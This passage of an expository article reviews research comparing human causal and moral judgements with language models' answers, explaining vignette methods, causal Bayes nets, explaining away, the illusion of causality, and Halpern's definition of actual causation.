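# Human causal and moral judgement as a model for how language models reason

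## What is being compared: human judgements and model answers

Causal judgement is deciding what brought an event about, and moral judgement is deciding whether someone acted rightly. Psychologists study both mostly by giving people short stories and asking a question about each. More recently, researchers have given the same stories to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one child. Suzy is sitting on it. Billy climbs on too, although the rules forbid him to, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. When asked whether Billy caused the horse to break, people tend to answer yes.

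Suzy's weight did as much to break the horse as Billy's, and the horse would have held if either child had been elsewhere. The difference is that Billy broke a rule. Psychologists use the term "causal selection" for singling out one contributing event as "the" cause, and "norm" for the kind of standard Billy violated. The rule he broke was a prescriptive norm, which concerns what ought to happen, whereas a statistical norm concerns what usually happens. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* gives an everyday parallel, a crash between a car that went through a green light and one that went through a red light.

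### Stories that differ in one feature

Experimenters call a story of this kind a vignette. To test whether Billy's lack of permission affects people's judgements, they can write a second version of the merry-go-round story in which he has permission to get on, keep every other word the same, and give each version to a different group of people. If fewer people in the second group name Billy as the cause, the missing permission accounts for the difference, since nothing else changed. A feature that has shifted answers in this way is called a factor.

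The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* reports the results for a well-known pair of cases from the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In both, the chairman of a company approves a new program for profit and says that he does not care what it does to the environment. When the program harms the environment, 82% of participants said that he harmed it intentionally. When it helps the environment, 77% said that he did not help it intentionally.

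Nie and colleagues gathered 144 causal vignettes from 20 published papers and labelled each one for six factors: how the contributing events combine, whether the agent knew that the act was abnormal, which type of norm was in play, whether the event violated it, whether the agent acted or failed to act, and when the event happened. Some researchers instead use anecdotes from the internet or stories written by crowd workers. These are closer to real life, but they differ from one another in dozens of ways at once, so nobody can tell which difference changed the answers.

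### General causes, actual causes and counterfactuals

The question about Billy concerns one horse on one occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) separates claims about particular events, such as "the drought caused the famine", from general claims, such as "drowsy driving causes crashes". The first kind concerns actual causation, also called token causation, and the second concerns general causation. Knowing the general facts does not settle the particular case. Everyone who reads the merry-go-round story knows that two children are too heavy for the horse, but they must still judge who broke it.

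Researchers often draw the general facts as a causal graph, a diagram of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. The merry-go-round needs three variables, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: Suzy is on the horse (*S*), Billy is on the horse (*B*), and the horse breaks (*K*). One arrow runs from *S* to *K* and another from *B* to *K*. Two separate causes pointing to one common effect make a collider. The arrows leave open how the two causes combine, so the full model adds an equation, here

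*K* = 1 if *S* = 1 and *B* = 1; otherwise *K* = 0.

This structure is conjunctive because the effect requires both causes. If the horse were so flimsy that any one child would break it, the arrows would stay the same but the "and" would become an "or", making the structure disjunctive.

In the equation, if *B* is 0 and *S* stays at 1, *K* is 0, so the horse would not have broken if Billy had stayed off. A claim of this form is a counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a family of theories that use such claims to explain what causal claims mean. The best known is David Lewis's, from 1973. The simplest test for causation is whether the effect would not have occurred without the cause.

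In the merry-go-round case, the simple counterfactual test counts both Billy and Suzy as causes, so it cannot explain why people choose Billy. In the flimsy horse case, it counts neither child as a cause, because either child alone would have broken the horse. Counterfactuals therefore explain only part of how people judge causes, and an account of these judgements must also include norms.

### The moral counterpart

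The moral stories are based on the trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone at a switch can turn it on to a side track, where it will kill one. The question is whether turning it is morally permissible. Answering yes means that the person may turn the trolley, not that they must. This question is separate from whether the person caused a death, since one can consistently hold that they did and that the act was permissible.

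Experimenters also vary the details of moral stories. Nie and colleagues took 62 moral vignettes from four papers and noted factors such as whether the agent used physical force on the victim and whether the harm would have happened anyway. In one, a teenager is about to set off a bomb that will kill him and the other people in a building, and the only way to save the others involves his death. He would have died anyway, his death is the means of saving the others, and causing it takes personal force. A single vignette can therefore combine factors that make people more lenient with factors that make them less lenient.

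The human answer to such a story is the proportion of people who said yes. Nie and colleagues collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each causal and moral vignette. For 75 of the 206 vignettes, between roughly 40% and 60% of the answers were yes, so there is no single human verdict for a model to match.

### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. In much of that writing, people tell one another what caused what, and *Causality in the human niche* (2025) points out that language models are beginning to draw on these causal descriptions, somewhat as a person learns causes from a trusted teacher without seeing them at work. Developers then usually train the model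 further on examples of instructions and good responses, and after that on human feedback. People rate or compare the model's outputs, and the training makes outputs like the preferred ones more probable. A finished model's moral verdict may therefore partly reflect the writing it was trained on or the raters' preferences.

A researcher questions a model by writing a prompt, which here contains the vignette, the question and perhaps a request to reply with one word. The prompt can also ask the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain of thought. The model computes its final answer from text that includes these steps, so they can change the answer. Developers have trained some newer models to produce the steps without being asked. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), which used a causal task first given to people, chain of thought generally brought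 the probability judgements of the less human-like models closer to the human ones.

To compare a model's output with 25 human answers, Nie and colleagues used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word where they could, and rescaled the two to sum to one. Those probabilities were not available for the chat models of 2023. The researchers asked these models the same question ten times for a few stories and got the same reply every time, so from then on they recorded a single reply and treated it as having a probability of one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that repeated answers from one model hardly vary in *CogGym*, a collection of 258 published experiments that they gave to 50 models. Because repeated answers did not capture the spread of opinion found among people, they asked each model to state how the answers would be distributed.

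### Three meanings of "reasoning like people"

In the plainest sense, a model reasons like people if it gives the same answers as most people across many stories. Wu and colleagues measure this with *R*², the square of the correlation between the average human response and the average model response; 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly. The models they tested came out between April 2024 and April 2026, and the best reached 0.59 on text experiments. When they split the human participants into two halves and compared those, *R*² was 0.93 after a correction for the smaller groups. Noise in the original human data does not seem to explain the gap. Wu and colleagues recruited 521 new participants for 15 of the experiments, and the new averages matched the original ones at 0.84, against 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

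Agreement on answers can be shallow. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) cites work by Albrecht and colleagues in 2022 on language models that scored above people on ethics datasets. The researchers could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. The models were evidently responding to morally irrelevant features of the wording.

This is why a second meaning, giving the same weight to the same factors, should be kept separate from the first. Suppose that 80% of people name Billy when the rules forbid him to get on, and 55% when he has permission. A model that says yes to everything agrees with the majority on both versions, but permission doesn't affect its answers, whereas it lowers the share of people who name Billy by 25 percentage points. Detecting this difference requires comparing answers across versions of a story, factor by factor. Nie and colleagues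 did this and found that the models of 2023 often weighted the factors differently from people. An overall score such as *R*² cannot show which features of a story a model responds to, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge of their own results.

Even identical weights would not establish a similar process, which is the third and most demanding meaning. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from memory research. In one task, participants see a run of letters and say whether the current letter matches the one two places back. Some letters are lures, which resemble a match without being one. People wrongly accept lures more often than ordinary non-matching letters, and so, on average, did 54 open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download). But the models also accepted ordinary non-matching letters 33% of the time, compared with 7% for people. Forgetting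 is an unlikely explanation of the models' errors, because the models, unlike the human participants, had the earlier letters in their input throughout. None of the 54 was among the largest commercial systems, and matching letters is very different from judging blame, but in blame judgements too, an effect in the same direction can come from different processes.

*Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) cautions that a model's written chain of thought may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. People's explanations of their own judgements have a similar weakness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which participants condemned an act by citing harms that the story had explicitly ruled out. When reminded of this, they kept their verdict and admitted that they could not say why. Psychologists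 cannot observe mental processes directly, so they infer them from behaviour. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) describes the usual way to support such inferences, which is to look for several different kinds of experiment that converge on one conclusion. Claims about how a model reasons need at least this kind of converging evidence.

### Describing a judgement and endorsing it

None of these three kinds of likeness makes an answer right. Most people name Billy, but many philosophers hold that no psychological fact can by itself show what anyone ought to do. Human judgements are also sometimes inconsistent, so they cannot all be right. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the first option was described as "200 people will be saved", participants preferred it to a gamble by three to one.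 When it was described as 400 people dying, which is the same outcome, the preference almost exactly reversed. A model that reproduced this reversal would match human judgements, but at least one of its answers would have to be wrong.

For this reason Nie and colleagues report "agreement" with participants rather than "accuracy". Many of the questions also have no established correct answer, such as how much blame each of several people deserves. In comparisons of this kind, "alignment" means that a model's answers resemble human answers, whereas in AI safety it often means that a system does what it should.

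### Why developers and psychologists want to know

Developers have a practical interest, because models already give moral advice and act on people's behalf. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, worry that existing tests mainly check whether a model matches human judgements, which may reveal too little about the reasoning those uses require. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham gives the allocation of organ transplants as an example of what is at stake. It describes a paper in *Nature* by one of the university's researchers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, who argue that evidence of moral competence matters for both safe deployment and public trust. Wu and colleagues also mention companies that would like to test products on simulated customers, which is only worth doing if those customers react as real ones would.

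Psychologists would like to try out experiments on models before recruiting people. Matching human answers might be enough for that, at least when the new experiment is similar to old ones, but psychologists who hope to learn how the mind works need more than matching answers. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) explains that models appeal to them because researchers can open up a freely available model, alter it and watch what happens, which they cannot do to a person. They can also control what the model learns from. Biologists have raised newborn chicks among only slow-moving or only fast-moving objects to find out what experience chicks need to perceive objects. A psychologist could similarly train a model on selected text and see which human-like judgements still appear.

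## Judging how likely a cause or an effect is

People who name Billy as the cause of the broken horse know everything that happened. More often, people know only part of a story and have to estimate the rest, such as whether a sneezing colleague has a cold or whether a patient recovered because of a pill. Probability theory restricts which combinations of answers are consistent, though it doesn't supply the answers themselves. Psychologists have found several ways in which people's answers violate these restrictions, and researchers can check whether language models violate them in the same ways.

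### Causal Bayes nets and the noisy-OR rule

A causal graph shows which variables affect which others, but not how strongly. A causal Bayes net adds the numbers. It assigns a starting probability, called a prior, to each variable that has no cause in the graph, and it assigns every other variable a probability for each combination of its direct causes. Take a collider in which a cold (*C1*) and hay fever (*C2*) are the causes and sneezing (*E*) is the effect, each with the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. The probability of any complete situation is then

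*P*(*C1*, *C2*, *E*) = *P*(*C1*) × *P*(*C2*) × *P*(*E* | *C1*, *C2*),

where the upright bar means "given". The cold and the hay fever have separate factors because no arrow connects them.

The last factor requires a rule for how the causes combine. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, use one called the leaky noisy-OR:

*P*(*E* = 1 | *C1*, *C2*) = 1 − (1 − *b*) (1 − *m1*)^*C1* (1 − *m2*)^*C2*

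The formula finds the probability that a person doesn't sneeze and subtracts it from 1. A cold causes sneezing with probability *m1*, hay fever with probability *m2*, and something else, such as dust, with probability *b* (the "leak"). A person doesn't sneeze only if none of these makes them sneeze, so the formula multiplies the probabilities that each one doesn't. An absent cause has an exponent of 0, so its factor is 1 and doesn't affect the product. If *m1* and *m2* are 1 and *b* is 0, the formula becomes the plain "or" in the example of the flimsy horse, which either child would have broken.

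Suppose a cold and hay fever each have a prior of 0.5, *m1* and *m2* are both 0.8, and *b* is 0.1. Before anyone hears a sneeze, each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25.

| Cold | Hay fever | Probability of sneezing | Probability of this combination together with sneezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| yes | no | 0.82 | 0.205 |
| no | yes | 0.82 | 0.205 |
| yes | yes | 0.964 | 0.241 |

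The last column adds up to 0.676, and the two rows with a cold make up 0.446 of it. Hearing a sneeze therefore raises the probability of a cold from 0.5 to about 0.66. If a test then rules out hay fever, only the first two rows remain, and the probability of a cold rises to 0.205 / 0.230, or about 0.89. If the test confirms hay fever, only the last two rows remain, and the probability falls to 0.241 / 0.446, or about 0.54, because hay fever already accounts for the sneezing. The gap between 0.89 and 0.54, about 0.35, is the amount of explaining away.

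Explaining away happens only when the effect has occurred. If the person is not sneezing, the probability of a cold under these numbers is one in six, whether or not they have hay fever.

When nobody knows whether the person is sneezing, learning whether they have hay fever should not change the estimated probability of a cold, because the two are independent. Changing the estimate is a Markov violation, which means treating two variables as related when the graph makes them independent. In a collider, the size of the violation is the absolute difference between *P*(*C1* = 1 | *C2* = 1) and *P*(*C1* = 1 | *C2* = 0), which should be zero.

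### How people answer

The human answers in this line of research come from an experiment that the psychologists Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann published in 2017. Their 48 participants, New York University undergraduates, learned about colliders from meteorology, economics and sociology. In one sociology version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each caused high socio-economic mobility. Rehder and Waldmann chose fields the students were unlikely to know much about, and reversed some links for some students so that, for example, high urbanisation caused low mobility instead, to make it harder to answer from general knowledge.

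After a test on this material, the students used a slider from 0 to 100 to answer 11 kinds of question, with a diagram of the collider on the screen throughout. Three kinds were about how likely the effect was given the state of the causes, two were about one cause given the other, and six were about a cause given the effect, sometimes with the other cause known too. Nobody told the students how strong the causes were or how often the effect occurred without them, so no single answer could be wrong, and only the pattern across answers could show a bias.

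The students rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present, as they should. But their explaining away came to only about 0.1, and they rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, which is a Markov violation. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, also report that people typically explain away less than the causal structure predicts.

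Weak explaining away can be correct. Someone who believes that each cause works only half the time (*m1* = *m2* = 0.5) and that the effect often happens anyway (*b* = 0.3) should show explaining away of only about 0.12, which is close to what the students showed. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) estimated the priors and strengths that best fitted the students' answers, using an S-shaped logistic rule because it fitted better than the noisy-OR. Putting their average estimates for the students into that rule gives explaining away of about 0.18. This check is rough because it uses averages over 48 people, but it suggests that the students explained away less than their own apparent assumptions required, and that the shortfall was much smaller than a comparison with 0.35 would imply. Markov violations are harder to excuse, because no choice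 of strengths produces one.

Zachary Davis and Rehder proposed the mutation sampler in 2020 to explain both patterns. They suppose that a person estimates a probability by imagining possible situations, starting from one in which everything is present or everything is absent and changing it step by step. This would give the correct answer with unlimited time, but a person who stops after a few steps has mostly considered situations near the starting point, where both causes are present or both are absent. The causes then seem correlated, which produces Markov violations and weakens explaining away.

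### Four models in 2025

Dettki and colleagues gave the students' questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro. Each prompt contained the description of the collider, one question and a request to reply with only a number. The researchers set the models' temperature to zero to minimize randomness in the choice of each word. They compared the models' answers with the students' using rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of answers have the same order from lowest to highest. The correlation was 0.63 for both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, 0.46 for GPT-3.5 and 0.37 for Gemini Pro.

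All four models rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present. GPT-4o showed the most explaining away, followed by Claude 3 Opus, and both showed more than the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead wrongly rated a cause as more likely when the other cause was also present. These two also made larger Markov violations than the students. Claude 3 Opus came closest to treating the causes as independent, while GPT-4o erred in the opposite direction from people, rating one cause as slightly less likely when the other was present.

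The two models whose answers correlated best with people's therefore also showed people's biases least. This is possible because a correlation over all 11 kinds of question depends mostly on large differences, such as whether the effect occurred, and the biases involve much smaller ones.

Answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also fitted a single causal Bayes net better than the students' answers did, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.89 against 0.78. A good fit summarises the answers but doesn't show what computation produced them. In the fitted nets, the estimated strengths of the two causes differed by only 0.12 for the average student, but by at least 0.45 for every model. The students seem to have reasoned mostly from the structure they had just learned, while the models also drew on what they had already learned about cities, religion or interest rates.

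Some of the difference between the models and people may come from the slider the students used to give their ratings. It started at 50, which could have pulled their answers towards the middle. Their average ratings spanned 66 points, compared with at least 78 for each model. Explaining away is measured as the difference between two ratings, so a narrower range also makes it look smaller.

### More than twenty models in 2026

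The 2026 paper, also circulated as *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, repeats the comparison with more than 20 models. Most of them explained away more strongly than the students and made almost no Markov violations, but a minority made violations like the human ones. Dettki and colleagues also tried chain of thought, which brought the less human-like models closer to people, up to a correlation of about 0.85.

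The paper measures how literally people and models take the causal story by averaging the fitted strengths *m1* and *m2* and subtracting the leak *b*. A value of 1 means that either stated cause always produces the effect and nothing else does. Lower values mean that the causes sometimes fail or that unmentioned factors also produce the effect. Most models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to 1. A few models scored below the students when they answered directly, but with chain of thought they scored about the same as the students or slightly higher.

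This literalness accounts for part of the models' advantage in explaining away. With even priors, a reasoner for whom *m1* and *m2* are 1 and *b* is 0 shows explaining away of 0.5, the most the noisy-OR allows. In the example with strengths of 0.8 and a leak of 0.1, the literalness score is 0.7 and explaining away is 0.35. In the example with strengths of 0.5 and a leak of 0.3, they are 0.2 and 0.12. So a model can explain away more than a person just because it assumes stronger causes, without being any better at inference. The models' low rate of Markov violations is better evidence that they avoid a human error, since independence should hold whatever the strengths are.

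The students may not be wrong to read the story less literally, either. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts did not specify whether causes that the story leaves out should count. A student who thinks that good schools also raise social mobility is reading the story as a description of the real world, where most effects have many causes, while a model that considers only urbanisation and religion is treating the story as complete. Both readings are reasonable, and the authors say that this ambiguity could partly explain the gap. They expect models to complement people where human biases do harm, but warn that a literal style may fail in inherently uncertain situations.

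To find out whether the models were relying on familiar content, the researchers replaced words such as "urbanization" with random ten-character strings. In some versions they inserted irrelevant text, either dummy Latin or a sentence from one of the other stories. They tested each version with and without chain of thought, which made eight conditions. Irrelevant text made the answers harder to describe with one causal Bayes net, especially when the names were also random strings, and it made Markov violations more common. The violations were still smaller than the students', but the students had read clean text with meaningful words. The study has no human answers for the altered versions, so it cannot show whether people would have done better or worse on them.

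Chain of thought made many models' answers more consistent. To measure consistency, Dettki and colleagues fitted a causal Bayes net to ten of the 11 kinds of question and used it to predict the answers to the eleventh. The predictions improved when models reasoned step by step, most of all when the prompt contained irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied a good deal when it answered directly, but much less with chain of thought.

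The fits in the 2025 paper suggested that the models used what they knew about each field, but in the later paper the overall spread of each model's answers did not differ detectably between the weather, economics and sociology stories. Both results can hold, because changes in particular links can cancel out in a comparison of overall spreads. Together, they leave some doubt about how much background knowledge matters in this task. Both papers cover only one causal graph, so they do not show how models would handle longer or more complex ones.

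Other tests supply all the numbers, so they have a right answer. In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a set of 10,000 causal questions that include the probabilities needed to solve them. If the question about the sneezing colleague had included the priors, strengths and leak given above, the only correct probability of a cold in someone with hay fever would have been 0.54. Such questions measure whether a model can apply the rules of probability, but they are little help in finding out what it assumes without the numbers. Dettki and colleagues also point out that solving them takes a college statistics course and pen and paper, which makes it hard to use them to compare models with ordinary people.

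### A cause in the middle of a chain

People also break the independence rules in structures other than the collider. In *Chain Versus Common Cause*, Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues (2024) studied how likely people think it is that one event leads to another, for example that more loan defaults lead to more inflation. Some of their 323 participants read about this link alone. Others read that high interest rates lead to loan defaults, which lead to inflation, so the defaults were the middle of a chain. A third group read that the defaults had two separate effects, one of them inflation. The link from defaults to inflation should be equally strong in all three stories, because once we know the defaults have happened, their cause and their other effects don't change how likely inflation is.

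People rated the link about 7 points higher on a 100-point scale when it was part of a chain than when it was on its own, and about 9 points higher than when it was in the story with two effects. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that people see the middle of a chain as a mechanism, and therefore as reliable. The evidence for these differences is mixed. Standard significance tests gave *p* values of about 0.01, but the Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference and no difference, were 0.86 and 0.71. A Bayes factor of 1 favours neither, so these values do not support a difference.

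The researchers gave the same stories to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Luminous Supreme Control, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha. They collected 100 answers to each question at each of 21 temperature settings. The average rating across all answers was 67.6 for the chain, 64.9 for the story with two effects and 55.1 for the single link. Keshmirian and colleagues describe this as a bias similar to the human one. They conclude that people do not learn the bias only by acting on the world, since language models have learned from text. But the human participants rated the single link and the link in the two-effect story about the same, while the models rated them almost 10 points apart. Most of the increase in the models' ratings seems to have come from the mention of a third event, regardless of its place in the causal structure.

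The comparison also depends on temperature. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4 showed no preference for chains. Its answers most resembled people's between 1.0 and 1.9, and became close to random above that. The authors caution that 100 random draws from one model differ in kind from the answers of 100 people.

### Seeing a cause where there is none

In the studies so far, participants read in a story that one thing causes another. People often have to work that out from a series of cases, and psychologists use the contingency judgement task to study how they do it. Participants see records of 20 to 100 patients, usually one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a medicine and whether the patient recovered. At the end, participants rate how effective the medicine is, from 0 to 100.

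The standard measure of what the records show is the difference between two probabilities:

Δ*P* = *P*(*E* | *C*) − *P*(*E* | not *C*)

Here *C* is taking the medicine and *E* is recovering. A positive Δ*P* means that recovery is more common with the medicine, and a negative one that it is less common. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, give an example in which it is zero:

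| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

Forty per cent of the patients recovered whether or not they took the pill, so Δ*P* = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. People who see records like these often say the pill works to some extent. Psychologists call this the illusion of causality, and it is easy to understand because 40 patients took the pill and got better.

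Carro and colleagues wrote 1,000 sets of records with a Δ*P* of zero and gave them to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some sets were about familiar remedies such as paracetamol for fever, some were about alternative treatments such as acupuncture, and others were about unnamed or invented treatments, such as "Glimber" for the disorder "Drizzlemorn". The prompt usually cast the model as a doctor, listed all the records in the set and ended with a request for a number with no explanation.

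All three models tended to find an effect. GPT-4o mini gave an average rating of 76 and never answered 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 41 and answered 0 in 4.6% of cases, while Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 33 and answered 0 in 20.5%. Knowledge of real medicines cannot explain this, since the models rated invented and unnamed treatments slightly higher, if anything. These averages come from runs at a temperature of 1. The table for temperature 0 gives identical figures, which looks like a copying error, but a separate run at the models' default settings gave similar averages.

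Zero is a strict standard, however. With ten patients in each group, a drug that raised the recovery rate from 40% to 60% would show no benefit about one time in four. A careful reader of 20 records might therefore think the drug could have some effect, and the scale has no negative values for possible harm. The scale also labels 50 as "quite effective", which pushes answers up. These points might justify a rating of 10 or 20, but hardly an average of 76. Carro and colleagues add that models may simply avoid the ends of a scale. They had no human participants and consider earlier human results too different in method for a fair comparison, so their study does not show whether the models were more or less prone to the illusion than people.

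### Why the two tasks give different pictures

Language models can look less biased than people in the collider studies and unable to recognise the absence of a cause in the contingency study, partly because the tasks measure different things. Explaining away and Markov violations are measured as differences between two of a model's answers, so a habit of answering too high or avoiding zero largely cancels out. In the contingency task, the full effect of that habit is counted as a causal illusion. If the researchers had also included medicines that worked, they could have compared the ratings for useful and useless ones. A model that gave 76 to a useless medicine and 95 to a good one would be using the scale badly but would still be sensitive to the evidence. Carro and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

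The tasks also differ in what the model has to do. A collider prompt states the causal links in words, and the model has to apply them to one or two observations. In the contingency task, the model must sort up to 100 records into four groups, count them and compare two proportions. These models were asked for only a number, so they could not write out the counts first, although Carro and colleagues expected the list format to make the task easy for a computer. They did not try chain of thought, which helped many models on the noisier collider prompts. The three models they tested date from 2024, so the size of the illusion in later models is an open question.

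Both results might also come from a tendency to accept stated causal links without checking them. This would help a model with the collider, where the prompt presents the links as facts and taking them literally leads to strong explaining away. It would hurt in the contingency task, where the prompts suggest that the treatment might work and the model must judge from the records instead. One test would be to keep the same records but rewrite the contingency prompts to describe the treatment as probably useless. If the ratings fell sharply, the models would be following the description more than the data.

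## How people decide which event was the cause

Even people who know everything that happened have to decide which events count as causes, and which of those to name. Lawyers decide which events count using the simple counterfactual test, which they call the but-for test. Under this test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test works in most everyday cases, but it fails when one event causes the outcome before a second event would have caused it anyway.

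### When one cause forestalls another

Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle, and both have perfect aim. Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's stone would have broken the bottle anyway, so by the but-for test her throw was not a cause, which is plainly wrong. Philosophers call this preemption.

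To repair this, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed in 2001 to apply the test in a situation where Billy does not throw. There the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw passes. But Billy's throw would also pass if the test were applied in a situation where Suzy does not throw, so a usable definition has to limit which situations one may consider. Halpern and Pearl revised their limits in 2005, and *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) replaced them with a simpler rule. Under this rule, one may hold parts of the situation as they actually were, but may set only the candidate cause to a new value.

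His definition has three clauses:

- AC1: The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: There is some other value of the candidate cause, and some set of other variables (possibly none), such that the outcome does not happen when the candidate takes the other value and the variables in the set keep their actual values.
- AC3: The candidate contains nothing superfluous. "Dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" did not cause a fire if dropping the cigarette meets the first two clauses without the sneeze.

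People think Suzy broke the bottle because her stone hit it and Billy's did not, so the causal model has to include the hits as well as the throws. It needs five variables: Suzy throws (*ST*), Billy throws (*BT*), Suzy's stone hits (*SH*), Billy's stone hits (*BH*) and the bottle shatters (*BS*). Suzy's stone hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not hit. The bottle shatters if either stone hits.

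| Situation | *ST* | *BT* | *SH* | *BH* | *BS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, and *BH* stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails. In the third row, *BH* keeps its actual value of 0, and the bottle survives, so her throw satisfies AC2. It also satisfies AC1, because she did throw and the bottle did shatter, and AC3, because a single event has no parts to drop. Billy's throw fails AC2. Without it, Suzy's stone still hits, and AC2 doesn't allow *SH* to be held at 0 because its actual value was 1.

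The third row describes an odd world where a perfectly aimed stone misses a bottle that nothing else has touched. Halpern defends the definition by saying that it follows the way people argue. To show that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, people point to what actually happened to the two stones.

A more serious worry is that the verdict depends on which variables the modeller includes. Without *SH* and *BH*, the model has the same form as the one for the flimsy horse that either child would have broken. Under the definition, the two throws together are then the cause, and each throw is only part of it. Halpern regards this dependence as a strength, because putting the mechanism into a model signals that the mechanism matters. He also concedes that he knows no way to prove a definition of causation right, only ways to show that it is useful.

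One of his examples does make the new rule look useful. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate on the ballot gets no votes. Unlike the 2015 version, the two earlier versions of the definition count B's voters among the causes of A's victory, because they allow imagined situations in which many of A's supporters switch to the third candidate.

### Why a definition of cause does not select one

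In the merry-go-round case, the definition counts both children as causes, as the but-for test does. Halpern gets the same result for a forest fire that needed both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. The definition doesn't explain why people name Billy as the cause.

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, distinguish the question of which factors contributed to an outcome from the question of why people single out one of them as the cause. When lightning sets a forest alight, the lightning and the oxygen in the air both play a part, but the colour of the trees does not. Definitions like Halpern's capture this difference, but people also treat the lightning as more of a cause than the oxygen. Someone could in principle know exactly how the fire started without having that intuition, so knowledge of the causal structure cannot fully explain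 it.

Whether something counts as a cause at all may also depend on more than the structure. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard has put an antidote in it anyway, and the man survives. He would have survived with either no poison or an antidote, just as the flimsy horse would have broken under either child alone. The equations have the same form, and in each story both conditions hold. Yet it sounds reasonable to say that each child helped to break the horse, while most people would deny that the antidote saved the man.

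*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) concluded that causation depends on what is normal as well as on the structural equations. Halpern and Hitchcock later ranked situations by how normal they are, and allowed only those at least as normal as what actually happened to support a causal claim. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison someone who has been given an antidote. A world where the assassin uses the poison is less normal than what happened, so the antidote doesn't count as a cause of the person's survival.

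### How norms change the answer

In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published a story that has become the standard example of how norms affect which event people pick as the cause. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own, and she has repeatedly emailed them to say so. Both groups take pens anyway. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a second version in which professors may take pens too. People are significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem in this version, although professors take pens just as often in both.

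Other experiments separate what people ought to do from what they usually do. In one that Icard and colleagues report, assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were not allowed to but always did. Participants still tended to name the professor as the cause. In another, people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia also disagreed about whether the people who carried them out had caused the results.

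Norms about what usually happens also affect which event people call the cause, even where nobody could have done wrong. In a 2015 study by Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues, Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, and he wins only if the coin lands heads and the dice total is high enough. He gets heads and a 12. When he needed a total above 2, which is almost certain, people readily said that he won because of the coin. When he needed a total above 11, they were less willing to say so, although nothing about the coin had changed. The researchers use the term supersession for cases where one event seems less of a cause because another was abnormal. The effect disappeared when either heads or a high enough total was sufficient to win.

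Hitchcock and Knobe suggested in 2009 that norms influence causal judgements by directing people's attention to some counterfactuals rather than others. People readily imagine the professor not taking a pen, because he shouldn't have taken one, and in that situation the problem doesn't arise. They are less likely to imagine the assistant not taking one.

### Necessity, sufficiency and a reversal

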